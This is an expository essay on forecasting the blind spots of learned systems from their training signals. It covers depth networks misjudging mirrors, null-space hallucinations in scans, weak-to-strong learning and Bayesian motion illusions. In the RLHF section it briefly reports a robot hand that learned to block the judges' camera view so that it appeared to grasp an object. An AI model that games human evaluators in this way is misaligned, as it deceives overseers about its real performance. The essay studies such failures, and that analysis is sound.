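# Predicting a learned system's blind spots from its training signal

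## Training signals, their assumptions and blind spots

A learned system is a computer program that acquires its behaviour from examples, guided by a score meant to reflect how well it is doing. The score usually measures a substitute that is easier to obtain than what the program's makers want, such as whether two photographs agree or which of two answers a person prefers. The substitute is a good guide only while certain assumptions hold, and someone who knows those assumptions can try to predict where the finished system will be wrong.

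A network can learn to judge distances from video alone. It estimates how far away everything in a frame is, uses the estimates to rebuild the frame from a neighbouring one, and scores well if the rebuilt picture matches the real one. This method fails on mirrors. *Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation Robust to Reflective Surface Leveraged by Triplet Mining* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a reflective area shifts between views by an amount that matches the distance of the reflected object, so the network learns to place the mirror's surface as far away as the room it reflects. *3D Distillation* (Shi, Dikov and colleagues, 2023) had already traced the same error in the highlights that lamps leave on shiny tables and floors. On a shiny tabletop, the network gets the best score there by estimating the distance of the lamp's mirror image, which seems to lie far behind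 the surface, instead of the tabletop's true distance.

### Signal and target

The training signal is the quantity that training makes a system match or maximize, together with the process that produces that quantity. The target is what the system's makers want it to get right. In the mirror case, the signal is the agreement between two pictures produced by light, surfaces and a camera. The target is the distance to the glass.

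The definition of a training signal should include the process that produces it, because the signal's assumptions come from that process. Two pictures of a point agree only if the point sends the same colour towards both camera positions, as a matte surface does but a mirror does not. A person who compares two answers can mark down only the mistakes they notice. A scanner measures only what its rays pass through. Gianni (2026), in *Predicting silent failures of learned inference under restricted access*, simulated an X-ray scanner and removed every ray that crossed a small disc inside the object, so no change inside the disc could alter the measurements. Mathematicians use the term null space for the set of changes that leave the measurements the same.

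Whether an output counts as an error depends on the target, so a forecast of failure can be checked only if it states the target. For example, the distance to a room reflected in a mirror is the wrong output for a robot that must not drive into the mirror. *EfficientDepth* (2025) describes a network for view synthesis, the making of new views of a scene from existing ones, where that distance is the desired output because it puts the reflections in the right place in the new view.

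### How training uses the signal

A neural network is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is small when the network's output fits the training signal. At each step, the program runs some examples through the network, computes the loss, works out which way to change each weight to lower it, and changes all the weights slightly. The simplest version of this step is θ → θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope and η for the step size. In *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) trained a depth network on 39,810 sets of three video frames, using twelve sets per step. Twenty passes through the data took twelve hours on one graphics processor. The procedure never uses the target, in this case the true depth.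 If two answers give the same loss, the steps favour neither, and if a wrong answer gives a lower loss than the right one, the steps lead towards the wrong answer.

Godard and colleagues' network is trained by self-supervised depth estimation, which teaches a network to predict distances from images without measured distances. One network predicts a distance for every pixel in a single frame. A second estimates how the camera moved between that frame and its neighbours. From the distances and the movement, the program calculates where each point should appear in a neighbouring frame and copies the colour there to rebuild the original frame. Both networks train together to minimise the photometric loss, which is the difference in appearance between the rebuilt frame and the real one. The method assumes a moving camera, a still scene and Lambertian surfaces, which are matte and look equally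 bright from every direction. These assumptions are hard to meet in endoscopy, the filming of the inside of the body. As *SHADeS* (2025) points out, the light source there moves and the tissue is wet, shiny and easily deformed.

For chatbots, the training signal comes from people. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the usual method, RLHF, into three steps. First, people compare or rate outputs from a model that can already write. Second, another network, the reward model, is trained to predict those judgements so that it can score outputs no person has read. Third, the writing model, now called the policy (a rule for choosing outputs or actions), is trained to score well with the reward model. The signal is therefore based on human approval, which can differ from the quality of the output. The paper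 describes an experiment in which people judged a robot hand from flat images while it learned to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because the judges could not tell this from reaching for it.

### Uninformative and misleading regions

Suppose a pupil learns spelling only from the red underlines of a spell-checker. The checker looks each word up in a list, and this method relies on the assumption that a listed word is the right word. If the pupil writes "form" instead of "from", no underline appears, just as none would appear under "from". This is an uninformative region, a set of inputs for which right and wrong answers score about equally under the training signal. If the pupil correctly writes the name of a small village that isn't on the list, the checker underlines it and suggests a common word instead. This is a misleading region, where a wrong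 answer scores better than the right one.

When a depth model is trained by rebuilding pictures from its predicted distances, the training signal can be ambiguous in some places and misleading in others. On a blank white wall, many different distances rebuild the picture equally well because one white patch looks like the next. Godard and colleagues found that earlier training schemes tended to leave holes in large, low-texture areas of the coarser depth maps, which they attributed to an ambiguous loss. A lamp's highlight on a table is misleading because a wrong distance can rebuild it better than the right one.

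Uninformative and misleading regions need different remedies. In an uninformative region, something other than the signal determines the answer, often a prior, which is what a system treats as likely before it takes in the evidence. A prior can be right, as when Godard and colleagues penalize abrupt changes in depth where the image is smooth, which is a sensible guess for a wall. In a misleading region, the loss works against a better prior, and further training on the same views should only strengthen the error.

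Both terms describe the signal, whereas a blind spot is a property of the trained system. It is a describable class of inputs on which the system is systematically wrong and its training signal does not correct the error. For example, a pupil who still writes "form" for "from" after years of practice has a blind spot. Scattered errors with nothing in common are not a blind spot, and neither is an uninformative region in which the system happens to guess well.

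### Why visual illusions belong here

Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021) point out in *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss* that human visual systems also never had access to the truth about what causes an image. Whatever these systems have learned about surfaces and lighting came from images, over a lifetime or over evolution. Illusions are errors of these systems, and we can ask whether they follow from what the systems had to assume, as we can for the depth network's errors.

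Some vision scientists deny that images are so ambiguous. Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, argues that vision could never have got started if its input were as ambiguous as the textbooks hold. Following the psychologist James Gibson, he holds that an animal's natural surroundings contain patterns that determine what it needs to perceive. One of his examples is a weakly electric fish, *Gnathonemus petersii*, which senses objects by the "shadow" they cast in its own electric field. The ratio of the steepness of the shadow's edge to the shadow's peak gives the distance of most objects, whatever their size, shape or material. A perfect metal sphere is an exception. At 3 cm it produces the same ratio as a cube at 4.5 cm, and when experimenters tested the fish with spheres, its judgements shifted by the predicted 1.5 cm. Such spheres are rare where the fish lives, so the mistake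 does it little harm. On either view of how ambiguous images are, errors are to be expected where a regularity of the usual surroundings no longer holds.

### Explaining, naming and ranking failures

Three claims about such errors are easy to confuse. The weakest is that the training signal explains a failure after the fact. For example, depth networks trained on driving footage sometimes show cars as holes of infinite depth. Godard and colleagues connect this with cars that were moving in the training videos, because a car that keeps pace with the camera stays in the same place in the image, as a very distant object would. The explanation is convincing, but it came after the holes were observed, and once a failure is known, it is rarely hard to find some assumption that the case violates.

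A stronger claim is that the training signal lets someone predict the kind of failure in advance. This requires a forecast, a statement of where a system will fail that its author commits to before observing the failures. The blind spot in the human eye is a famous near-example. Ramachandran, in the encyclopedia entry *blind spot* (updated 2018), credits the seventeenth-century scientist Edme Mariotte with predicting it from anatomy. The eye has no light-sensitive cells where the optic nerve leaves it, and the review *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in* gives the width of this gap as about 5 degrees. People do not notice the gap because the other eye covers the same place and the brain fills it in from its surroundings.

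Mariotte's own letter, which Justel passed on in *A New Discovery Touching Vision* (1668), supports a slightly weaker description, in which he knew from anatomy where to look but recorded no prediction. He had seen in dissections that the nerve enters off centre, towards the nose. He fixed one paper to a wall and another about two feet to the right and a little lower, shut his left eye, stared at the first paper and backed away. At about ten feet the second paper vanished. He writes only that he did this "to find the consequence" of light falling on the nerve. The experiment did not settle the mechanism. Mariotte suspected from it that vision takes place in the membrane behind the retina, a doubtful inference to which his correspondent Pecquet objected at once.

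The most demanding claim is that one can rank the places and sizes of failures in advance. Gianni tested this with his simulated scanner. He specified 240 artificial changes to scanned objects and gave each a score meant to rank them by how often a learned system would be confidently wrong without triggering any of its internal checks. Before any trial, he locked the predictions with a hash, a digital fingerprint that exposes later changes to a file. The rank correlation between the scores and the observed failure rates, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.79 for one system and 0.84 for another. Both exceeded his success threshold of 0.5, but much cruder predictors would have too. Using only whether a change lay in the hidden disc gave 0.63 and 0.66. His forecast also drew on what the scanner could reach when in use, which is a simpler matter than what a signal teaches during training. The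 result does show that such ranking is possible, at least where the gap in the evidence is known exactly.

### Rival sources of failure

A system may have a predicted blind spot for reasons other than its training signal, the most obvious being gaps in the data. If a network misjudges mirrors because it has seen few of them, more examples under the same signal should help, but they should not help if the signal itself is misleading.

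*GIFT* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that depth foundation models, large general-purpose networks that benefit from computer-generated training images, also place a reflected room behind the wall. A mirror error alone therefore does not prove that the photometric loss caused it. Depth sensors are also unreliable on mirrors and glass, so errors in measured distances can enter the training or test data. *Mirror3D* (2021) shows that depth methods were ranked incorrectly on images with mirrors when the reference distances came from an imperfect scan.

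In *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, Corney and Lotto (2007) trained networks to predict how much light surfaces really reflect, using artificial scenes with uneven lighting. The networks learned from correct answers but still made systematic errors like human illusions. Learning to resolve ambiguous input from experience was enough to produce these errors.

A network's architecture, the way its parts connect, is another candidate, since it makes some patterns easier to pick up than others. The natural check is to change the architecture and keep the signal. Shi and colleagues trained three designs with the photometric loss and compared images that contain reflective surfaces with images that do not. The average error, as a share of the true distance, was higher on the reflective images for all three:

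| Network | Without reflective surfaces | With reflective surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 16.9% | 20.6% |
| HR-Depth | 16.9% | 21.3% |
| MonoViT | 14.0% | 17.9% |

The two sets show different rooms, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap. But a quirk of one design cannot explain it, nor can a mistake about the camera's movement, because Shi and colleagues supplied the true camera positions during training.

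The remaining alternative explanation for a fault is chance. Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce networks with different faults. For this reason, Storrs and colleagues trained ten copies of their network from different random starts. A fault that appears in only one copy may be an accident of that run, but one that appears in all ten needs another explanation. That could be the training signal, the data or the architecture, since the copies share all three.

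## How errors in a signal become errors in the learned system

A network trained on faulty readings learns a compromise between the conflicting readings of many similar inputs, so it does not reproduce every fault. The compromise depends on the loss and is easy to calculate for the common losses.

### What the loss settles on

Let x be an input such as a photograph, s the training signal for it, here a distance reading, and y(x) the target, the true distance. Readings can vary even when the input does not. Squared loss penalises an output z by (z − s)². Averaged over all the readings that can accompany one input, the penalty has two parts:

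E[(z − s)² | x] = (z − E[s|x])² + Var(s|x)

E[s|x] is the average reading given the input, and Var(s|x) is the spread of the readings around that average. The output z doesn't affect the spread, so the penalty is smallest when z equals the average. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training therefore approaches f*(x) = E[s|x]. The remaining error is b(x) = E[s|x] − y(x).

Absolute loss, |z − s|, leads to the median instead. Raising z slightly increases the penalty for each reading below z and reduces it by the same amount for each reading above. The total penalty is therefore lowest when equal numbers of readings lie on either side.

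Under squared loss, errors that average to zero cancel out given enough data. In *Noise2Noise*, Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) trained a network to remove grain from photographs without showing it a clean one. Each training pair was two noisy copies of the same picture, and the network had to turn one into the other. The network could not predict the random noise, so the training loss never fell, but it still learned to produce the clean picture, which is the average of all the noisy copies. It scored 31.61 decibels on a standard measure of picture quality, against 31.63 for the same network trained on clean pictures. With limited data, some noise remains, in proportion to the variance of the noise divided by the number of examples. *Lightweight Data-Free Denoising for Detail-Preserving Biomedical Image Restoration* (2025) describes the practical effect as a slight drop in performance.

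Errors that lean in one direction can carry over into the learned system. In another test, Lehtinen and colleagues covered parts of the pictures with random text in random colours. Training with squared loss pulled the restored pictures towards medium grey, the average colour of the text. Training with absolute loss restored them properly, because most pixels still had their own colour, so the median was correct. When the team replaced pixels with random colours, absolute loss worked until about half of the pixels were wrong, and then dark and bright areas drifted towards grey. A loss that targets the most common value showed little bias even when 90% of the pixels were replaced. Because the same faulty signal can be harmless under one loss and harmful under another, a forecast has to specify the loss.

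### A pane of glass

Suppose a pane of glass stands 1 m from a distance sensor, with a wall behind it at 3 m. In 70% of readings the sensor's light passes through the glass and returns the distance to the wall. In the other 30% it returns the distance to the glass. The percentages are invented, but real sensors do make this kind of mistake. The average penalties for three possible outputs are:

| Output | Squared loss | Absolute loss |
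|---|---|---|
| 1 m (the glass) | 2.80 | 1.40 |
| 2.4 m (the average) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 m (the wall) | 1.20 | 0.60 |

Squared loss leads to a predicted distance of 2.4 m, a point in empty air, and absolute loss leads to 3 m. The correct answer, 1 m, has the worst score of the three under both losses, which makes the pane a misleading region. A better sensor would reduce the error by an amount that depends on the loss. If 60% of readings came from the glass, squared loss would lead to 1.8 m, while absolute loss would lead to the correct 1 m.

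This calculation assumes that nothing in the photograph reveals which reading the sensor will give. If the sensor detects the glass when facing it directly but misses it at a slant, the network can use the angle visible in the photograph to learn 1 m for direct views and 3 m for slanted ones. The blind spot then covers only the slanted views, but the error there is the full 2 m.

Very clean glass can look like an open doorway, so the photograph may also fail to show whether there is a pane at all. The network then learns an average over panes and doorways, and even training on a perfect sensor's readings would not let it get both right. Lehtinen and colleagues describe the same effect in networks that enlarge small pictures. Many sharp pictures shrink to the same small one, so a network trained with squared loss produces their average, which is blurred. Every training picture is correct,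 but the small picture does not contain enough information to show which sharp one it came from.

### When the data leave the answer open

Researchers in medical imaging have studied this shortage of information precisely. They write y = Ax + noise, where x is now the object, y the measurements and A the effect of the scanner. The null space is the set of all changes d to the object for which Ad = 0. For example, if a scanner reports only the sum of two pixels, the objects (3, 5) and (4, 4) both give 8, so the change from one to the other, (1, −1), is in the null space.

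The same algebra applies to a network whose loss compares only predicted and actual measurements. The outputs x and x + d receive the same loss, so which one the network produces depends on its architecture, what it has learned from other examples, or any smoothness term added to the loss.

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, compared these three influences. They split an image into a part that the measurements determine and a part that lies in the null space. In the two-pixel example, (3, 5) splits into (4, 4), which follows from the sum, and (−1, 1), which does not affect it. An error in the null-space part comes from the prior, and the team calls it a hallucination. They then simulated brain scans by magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) with two thirds of the usual measurements missing, and filled the gap in three ways:

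- a penalty on abrupt changes in brightness;
- the structure of an untrained network, which makes some images easier to produce than others;
- a network that had learned from 2,500 scans of adult brains.

On new adult scans, the trained network made the smallest null-space errors, while the other two methods smoothed away fine structures. On scans of children with epilepsy, taken on different machines, the network lost its advantage and produced false structures. Both sets of scans were missing the same kind of measurements, so the null space is enough to identify where an error can occur, but the direction of the error depends on the prior. Null-space errors can be computed only when the true object is known, as in a simulation.

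The null space of a real scanner can be very large. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an MRI image with 65,536 pixels and a quarter as many measurements, which leaves 49,152 independent directions in which the image can change without changing the data. The paper also proves that good performance on one image can force an error on another. Suppose a small detail d has Ad = 0. The image gives identical data with or without the detail, so a program that correctly draws the detail when it is present will also draw it when it is absent.

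Their theorem also covers details that are merely hard to measure. Suppose the detail changes the data by at most δ and the program reproduces the detailed image to within δ. If the program's output never changes by more than L times the change in the data, then its output for the plain image, with noise of up to δ in the data, lies within (1 + 2L)δ of the detailed image. To demonstrate this, the team trained a network to reproduce a brain image with two added drawings, a Mickey Mouse in the null space and a thumb that strongly affected the data. Given the plain brain, the network added the Mickey Mouse but not the thumb. A network can also leave out a real tumour that barely affects the data.

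A follow-up paper, *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026), puts limits on the size of such errors before anyone trains a network. If the two most different realistic images that could have produced the same measurements are a distance D apart, any image a program returns from those measurements must be at least D/2 from one of them. If the returned image is realistic and fits the measurements, its error cannot exceed D. In a test with handwritten digits, the team shrank images from 28 × 28 pixels to 12 × 12 and trained the same network to restore them at three levels of noise. Without noise, no two digits in the collection had the same shrunken version, so D was zero, and the team found no false details in the first 100 test images. With more noise, both D and the number of false details rose.

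The limits give the possible size of an error but not which false image the program will produce. Estimating D also requires a collection in which several images fit the same measurements, and Iagaru and colleagues rarely found such images in a large MRI collection. For these cases they propose a manual check. A user takes a detail such as a cyst, removes the part of it that would affect the measurements, and pastes the rest into the reconstruction. If the result still looks realistic, the measurements cannot determine whether the cyst is there. Gianni points out that a change with Ad = 0 also leaves the program's reported uncertainty the same, so that uncertainty cannot replace the manual check.

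### A procedure for making a forecast

These results suggest a way to get from a signal's assumptions to a forecast:

1. List the assumptions under which the signal leads to the target.
2. For each assumption, find the inputs that break it.
3. Compare the loss for the right answer with the loss for plausible wrong ones, to decide whether the region is uninformative or misleading.
4. Work out the direction of the error. In a misleading region, calculate the average or median of the signal, depending on the loss. In an uninformative region, find out what the prior favours.

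Training on pairs of noisy photographs assumes that the noise averages to zero (step 1). Lehtinen and colleagues mention that this assumption fails where the camera cuts off noise above the maximum brightness it can record. The camera also cuts off noise at the dark end of its range, so the inputs to look for are very bright and very dark areas (step 2).

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and noise adds or subtracts 0.1 with equal chance. An area with a true brightness of 0.95 gives readings of 0.85 and 1, since the camera records 1.05 as 1. Their average, 0.925, has a lower squared loss than the true value, so the region is misleading (step 3). An area at 0.05 gives readings of 0 and 0.15, which average 0.075. The network should therefore make the brightest areas too dark and the darkest too bright, but restore the middle greys correctly (step 4). Anyone can check this forecast against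 long-exposure photographs, which contain little noise.

The second step is the hardest to do thoroughly because it depends on someone thinking of the right inputs. The fourth step requires facts about the signal, such as how often a sensor misses glass. Without them, we may still be able to predict that a distance estimate will be too large, but not by how much.

### When the learner departs from its signal

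The formula f*(x) = E[s|x] describes a network with unlimited data and enough capacity, trained to the lowest possible loss. Real training stops earlier. A network with too little capacity may fail to distinguish glass from open doorways even when the photograph shows which is which, and the wrong distances then affect doorways too. A network also sometimes turns out better than the signal that trained it.

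In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained large language models (students) on labels from much smaller ones (supervisors). They measured how much of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the student's potential performance with correct labels the student recovered. For example, if the supervisor scores 60% and the student would score 80% with correct labels, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap. They note that, with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels should copy its supervisor perfectly and recover nothing. On language tasks, a GPT-4 model with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. In reward modeling, students typically recovered only about 10%.

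The students copied some of their supervisor's errors. In many cases, they agreed with the supervisor more often than it was right, which is possible only if they shared some of its mistakes. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct answers. Larger students agreed with their supervisor's errors less than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them.

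Later theoretical papers offer several explanations. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a simple network that learns from an even simpler one. When data is plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but further training can undo the gain. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against too much training on weak labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations as greater capacity, stronger regularization (a preference for simpler solutions) and early stopping, and adds the number of examples the supervisor labels.

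For some learners, we can tell exactly which errors pass from supervisor to student. Suppose the true relationship is a straight line and the student can fit only straight lines. If the supervisor's labels are alternately too high and too low along the line, the student averages the errors away, but if they rise steadily too high from left to right, the student copies the full tilt. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a general version of this for squared loss and for students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, such as a linear layer on top of a fixed network. Such a student inherits the part of the error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of the paper's examples, two supervisors each have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one and 6 with the other, so a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to what a student will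 learn from it. The proof does not cover retraining a whole network, as in the experiments with GPT-4.

The errors in the glass pane and camera cases follow a simple rule that a network can easily learn, so they are likely to survive training. Burns and colleagues found in initial experiments that students improved more on their supervisors when the supervisors' errors were harder to imitate. They also warn that future models may copy human errors more readily than their students copied the errors of small models, because learning from human writing makes models good at predicting what people will say.

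A student can also use what it has already learned to correct its supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues added a loss term that favoured confident predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the share of the gap recovered on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had nine AI agents search for better methods, using small open models as supervisor and student. On a test of predicting which chat answers people prefer, the agents recovered 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for the best method that two of the researchers had tuned by hand. The agents could submit unlimited attempts and see each score, so the correct answers guided their search.

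The methods were less successful elsewhere. One that relied heavily on the student's own first guesses worked in mathematics but failed on computer code, where those guesses were much weaker. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the best methods on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, and gained half a point, which is within noise. Their explanation is that the model's own preferences between answers, as they had measured them, were too weak to correct the labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) treats the problem as deciding which labels to trust, and warns that confidently wrong labels can badly disrupt the student's learning when the inputs differ from those it trained on.

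Determining whether a student does better than its supervisor requires some correct answers from outside the signal. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, students and supervisors' labels, but in one a student does better than its supervisor and in the other it does worse. No amount of further unlabelled data can distinguish the two situations, but a limited number of correct labels can. The number needed depends on which differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation.

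## Motion illusions predicted from an assumption of slow movement

When the evidence fits several answers, the prior determines which one a system gives, and therefore the direction of its errors. Vision scientists have derived a group of human illusions this way from the single assumption that things usually move slowly or stay still. The assumption accounts well for illusions that were already known, but later tests have given mixed results.

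### The aperture problem

If you look at a plain ruler through a small hole in a card, so that only part of one long edge shows, the view doesn't change when the ruler slides along its length. When the ruler moves diagonally, the edge appears to move only at right angles to itself. Vision scientists call this the aperture problem.

The brain faces the same problem early in vision. Direction-sensitive cells in the primary visual cortex each respond to a small patch of the view. As *Comparing the influence of stimulus size and contrast on the perception of moving gratings and random dot patterns* explains, when an edge extends beyond a cell's patch, the cell can detect only motion at right angles to that edge. Later stages must combine many of these partial measurements.

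*Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002) discusses two simple rules for combining the motions of an object's edges. Each edge is compatible with many velocities, but two differently tilted edges of a rigid object have only one velocity in common. The first rule picks that velocity, which is the true one. The second rule averages the two edges' motions, each measured at right angles to the edge, and often gives the wrong direction.

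Human perception follows neither rule consistently. When a narrow, tilted rhombus moves horizontally, people see it move horizontally if its contrast with the background is high and diagonally if the contrast is low. A fat rhombus appears to move horizontally at either contrast. The brain might switch between rules, but Weiss and colleagues object that a complicated enough switching scheme could fit any experiment.

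### Deriving the illusions

Their own model starts from constant image intensity. A moving point keeps its brightness, so any change in brightness at a fixed place comes from movement. Let gx and gy be the slopes of brightness across and up the image, gt the change in brightness over time at a fixed place, and vx and vy the two parts of the velocity. Then:

gx·vx + gy·vy + gt = 0

For example, suppose brightness rises by 2 units per pixel towards the right, and the pattern moves right by 3 pixels per frame. A fixed pixel then darkens by 6 units per frame, which satisfies the motion equation because 2 × 3 − 6 = 0. But one equation cannot determine both the horizontal and vertical velocity, which is the aperture problem in algebraic form. Movement along an edge doesn't change the pixel's brightness, so this measurement cannot detect it.

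Next, the model adds Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise of width σ to the measurements. The left side of the equation no longer has to be exactly zero, but the further a velocity moves it from zero, the less likely that velocity is. The prior is also Gaussian, with width σp and its centre at zero speed, so before any evidence arrives, standing still is most likely and faster speeds are less likely.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the measurements. The most probable velocity is the one that minimises

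Σ(gx·vx + gy·vy + gt)² + λ(vx² + vy²), with λ = σ²/σp²

where the sum covers all the points that move together. The first term penalises velocities that fit the image badly, and the second penalises fast ones. Setting the slopes of this expression to zero gives the estimate:

v* = −(M + λI)⁻¹ b

Here M is a two-by-two matrix with Σgx² and Σgy² on its diagonal and Σgx·gy in both entries off the diagonal. The vector b contains Σgx·gt and Σgy·gt. I is the identity matrix, so adding λI to M adds λ to both of its diagonal entries.

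For a pattern that can only move sideways, M is a single number, S = Σgx². Since gt = −v·gx, the formula becomes v* = v·S/(S + λ). Halving the contrast halves every slope, which divides S by four. With λ = 1 and S = 9, the estimate is 0.90v. At half the contrast, S is 2.25 and the estimate falls to 0.69v. Low-contrast patterns should therefore look slower than high-contrast ones, as they do to most people.

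The rhombus illusion follows from the same shrinkage in two dimensions. Suppose the rhombus's long axis is tilted by 45°, so that horizontal movement has equal components across and along it. The sides of a narrow rhombus run almost parallel to this axis, so they provide good information about movement across it but poor information about movement along it. The prior therefore shrinks the estimate of movement along the axis more. The table gives the model's estimates for sides that lie 10° (narrow) or 40° (fat) from the axis, with illustrative values of λ = 1 and S = 200 for each pair of parallel sides. The faint shapes have a tenth of the contrast, so S = 2.

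| Rhombus | Movement kept across the axis | Movement kept along the axis | Error in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, bold | 100% | 92% | 2° |
| Narrow, faint | 80% | 11% | 37° |
| Fat, bold | 100% | 99% | 0° |
| Fat, faint | 70% | 62% | 3° |

Only the faint, narrow rhombus should appear to move diagonally, as people report.

### How much the model forecast

To test the model in more detail, Weiss and colleagues showed three people faint rhombuses ranging from thin to fat and had them indicate the direction of movement with a mouse cursor. The model closely fitted their answers. It has one free parameter, the ratio of σ to σp, which the team adjusted by hand to fit the data. The predicted effects kept the same direction when the team varied this ratio over a hundredfold range. No value of the ratio could make the model predict that people would be more accurate about narrow rhombuses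 than about fat ones, or about faint shapes than about bold ones.

The paper also applies the model to six other effects, most of them involving plaids, which are patterns made of two overlaid sets of stripes:

- A faint set of stripes looks slower than a bold one.
- A plaid appears to move more in the direction of its bolder stripes, especially when both sets are faint.
- People often confuse upward with downward motion when faint lines move at a slant, and do worse than if they guessed.
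- Some faint plaids appear to move about 55° away from their true direction, when that direction lies outside the two right-angle motions of the stripes.
- This error shrinks as the angle between the two sets of stripes grows.
- It also depends on how similar the speeds of the two sets are.

All six data sets came from papers published between 1990 and 1996. Weiss and colleagues set the free parameter separately for each experiment, and for two of them they also adjusted the amount of noise in people's decisions. Most of the model's success is therefore in explaining known results rather than predicting new ones. Deriving so many effects from one formula is still an achievement, since earlier researchers had proposed separate mechanisms for some of them.

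The assumption of slow movement also lacked direct support. In their commentary *Illusions, perception and Bayes*, Geisler and Kersten (2002) call the exact shape of the prior "still just an educated guess" and recommend measuring natural scenes. That is difficult for speed because the speeds that reach the eye depend on how the eyes, head and body move as well as on the scene, as Seriès and Seitz (2013) explain in *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*.

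Weiss and colleagues proposed a test that their model could fail. If the free parameter differs between people but stays constant within each person, someone who greatly underestimates the speed of faint stripes should also make larger errors in judging the direction of plaids.

### Working backwards to the prior

Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, tried to infer the prior from behaviour. Five people watched pairs of moving striped patches and chose the faster one, with 80 trials for each of 72 combinations of speed and contrast. An average error alone cannot reveal the prior, because a strong prior with little noise produces the same error as a weak prior with a lot of noise. In their model, the average perceived speed is approximately

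v + a(v)·σ²

where a(v) is the slope of the logarithm of the prior at speed v. The slope is negative wherever faster speeds are less likely. The inconsistency of a person's choices gives a separate estimate of σ, and then the slope can be calculated.

All five inferred priors favoured slow speeds, but they fell off much more gradually than a Gaussian. With constant noise, a Gaussian prior would make a faint pattern look slower by the same percentage at every speed. In the experiment, the slowing shrank at high speeds, and for some people it disappeared at 12 degrees per second. (A degree is roughly half the width of a thumb at arm's length.) The original Gaussian model fitted the choices much worse than the new one. For one person it did little better than chance, partly because the procedure concentrated trials where the two patches looked equally fast and choices were close to random.

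The better fit required a more flexible model. Stocker and Simoncelli mention that some earlier studies had found that fast patterns look faster when faint, the reverse of the usual effect. Their own data did not show this, but they note that their model could have fitted it with a prior that rises again at high speeds. Because the model can fit either result, it does not predict which one will occur. They suggest using each person's inferred prior to predict the same person's behaviour on a different task.

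Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (2014), in *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception*, found a pattern that no single prior can fit. Between 3% and 15% contrast, the apparent slowing of the fainter stripes was weaker at 8 and 12 degrees per second than at 1 and 4, but between 15% and 95% it was stronger at the higher speeds. Stocker and Simoncelli's model applies the same prior at every contrast, so if the effect weakens with speed for one pair of contrasts, it must weaken for the others too.

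Sotiropoulos and colleagues improved the fit by letting contrast distort the speed measurement before the prior acts on it. This reduced the squared error by 31%, but the fit improved only at low speeds. In their model, the prior accounts for only part of the illusion.

### When estimates move away from the prior

A prior can also push estimates away from common values. Vertical and horizontal edges are more common than slanted ones, yet people tend to see a nearly vertical line as more slanted than it is. Benjamin, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *Shared visual illusions between humans and artificial neural networks*, summarise an explanation by the vision scientists Wei and Stocker, in which a system with limited resources should measure common values more precisely than rare ones.

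*Efficient Coding in Visual Working Memory Accounts for Stimulus-Specific Variations in Recall* applies this to a line slightly clockwise of vertical. The cells that respond to near-vertical lines are densely packed and finely tuned, so their responses distinguish the line from a vertical one more easily than from a more slanted one. The plausible angles therefore extend further on the side away from vertical, and their average is more slanted than the true angle. *The size-weight illusion and beyond* gives the formula for the error as b(θ) = C·(1/p(θ)²)′, where p is the prior, C is a constant and the prime means the derivative. Because 1/p² is lowest at the most common value and rises on both sides, a positive C shifts estimates away from that value.

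The same reasoning could reverse the prediction for speed. *Prior Expectations in Visual Speed Perception Predict Encoding Characteristics of Neurons* (Zhang and Stocker, 2022) combines efficient measurement with a power-law prior that favors slow speeds. In a simple version, the prior is proportional to 1/v and the noise has a constant width h on a logarithmic scale of speed. If the measurement equals the true speed v, the most probable speed is v·exp(−h²), but the average of the plausible speeds is v·exp(h²/2). With h = 0.5, these are 0.78v and 1.13v. More noise therefore makes the pattern look slower if perception follows the most probable speed, but faster if it follows the average.

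Zhang and Stocker assume that people perceive the most probable speed, which gives the familiar slowing. Weiss and colleagues did not have to choose between the most probable speed and the average, because the two are the same for a Gaussian. Predicting from a prior therefore requires specifying how precisely the system measures different values and how it picks an answer, just as predicting from a training signal requires specifying the loss.

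Zhang and Stocker also tested their model against existing recordings of 480 cells in a motion area of monkeys' brains. If the brain measures common speeds more precisely, it should be possible to infer the prior from the sensitivity of these cells. A prior calculated this way predicted people's choices in the 2006 experiment as well as a prior fitted to those choices did.

### Predictions for new situations

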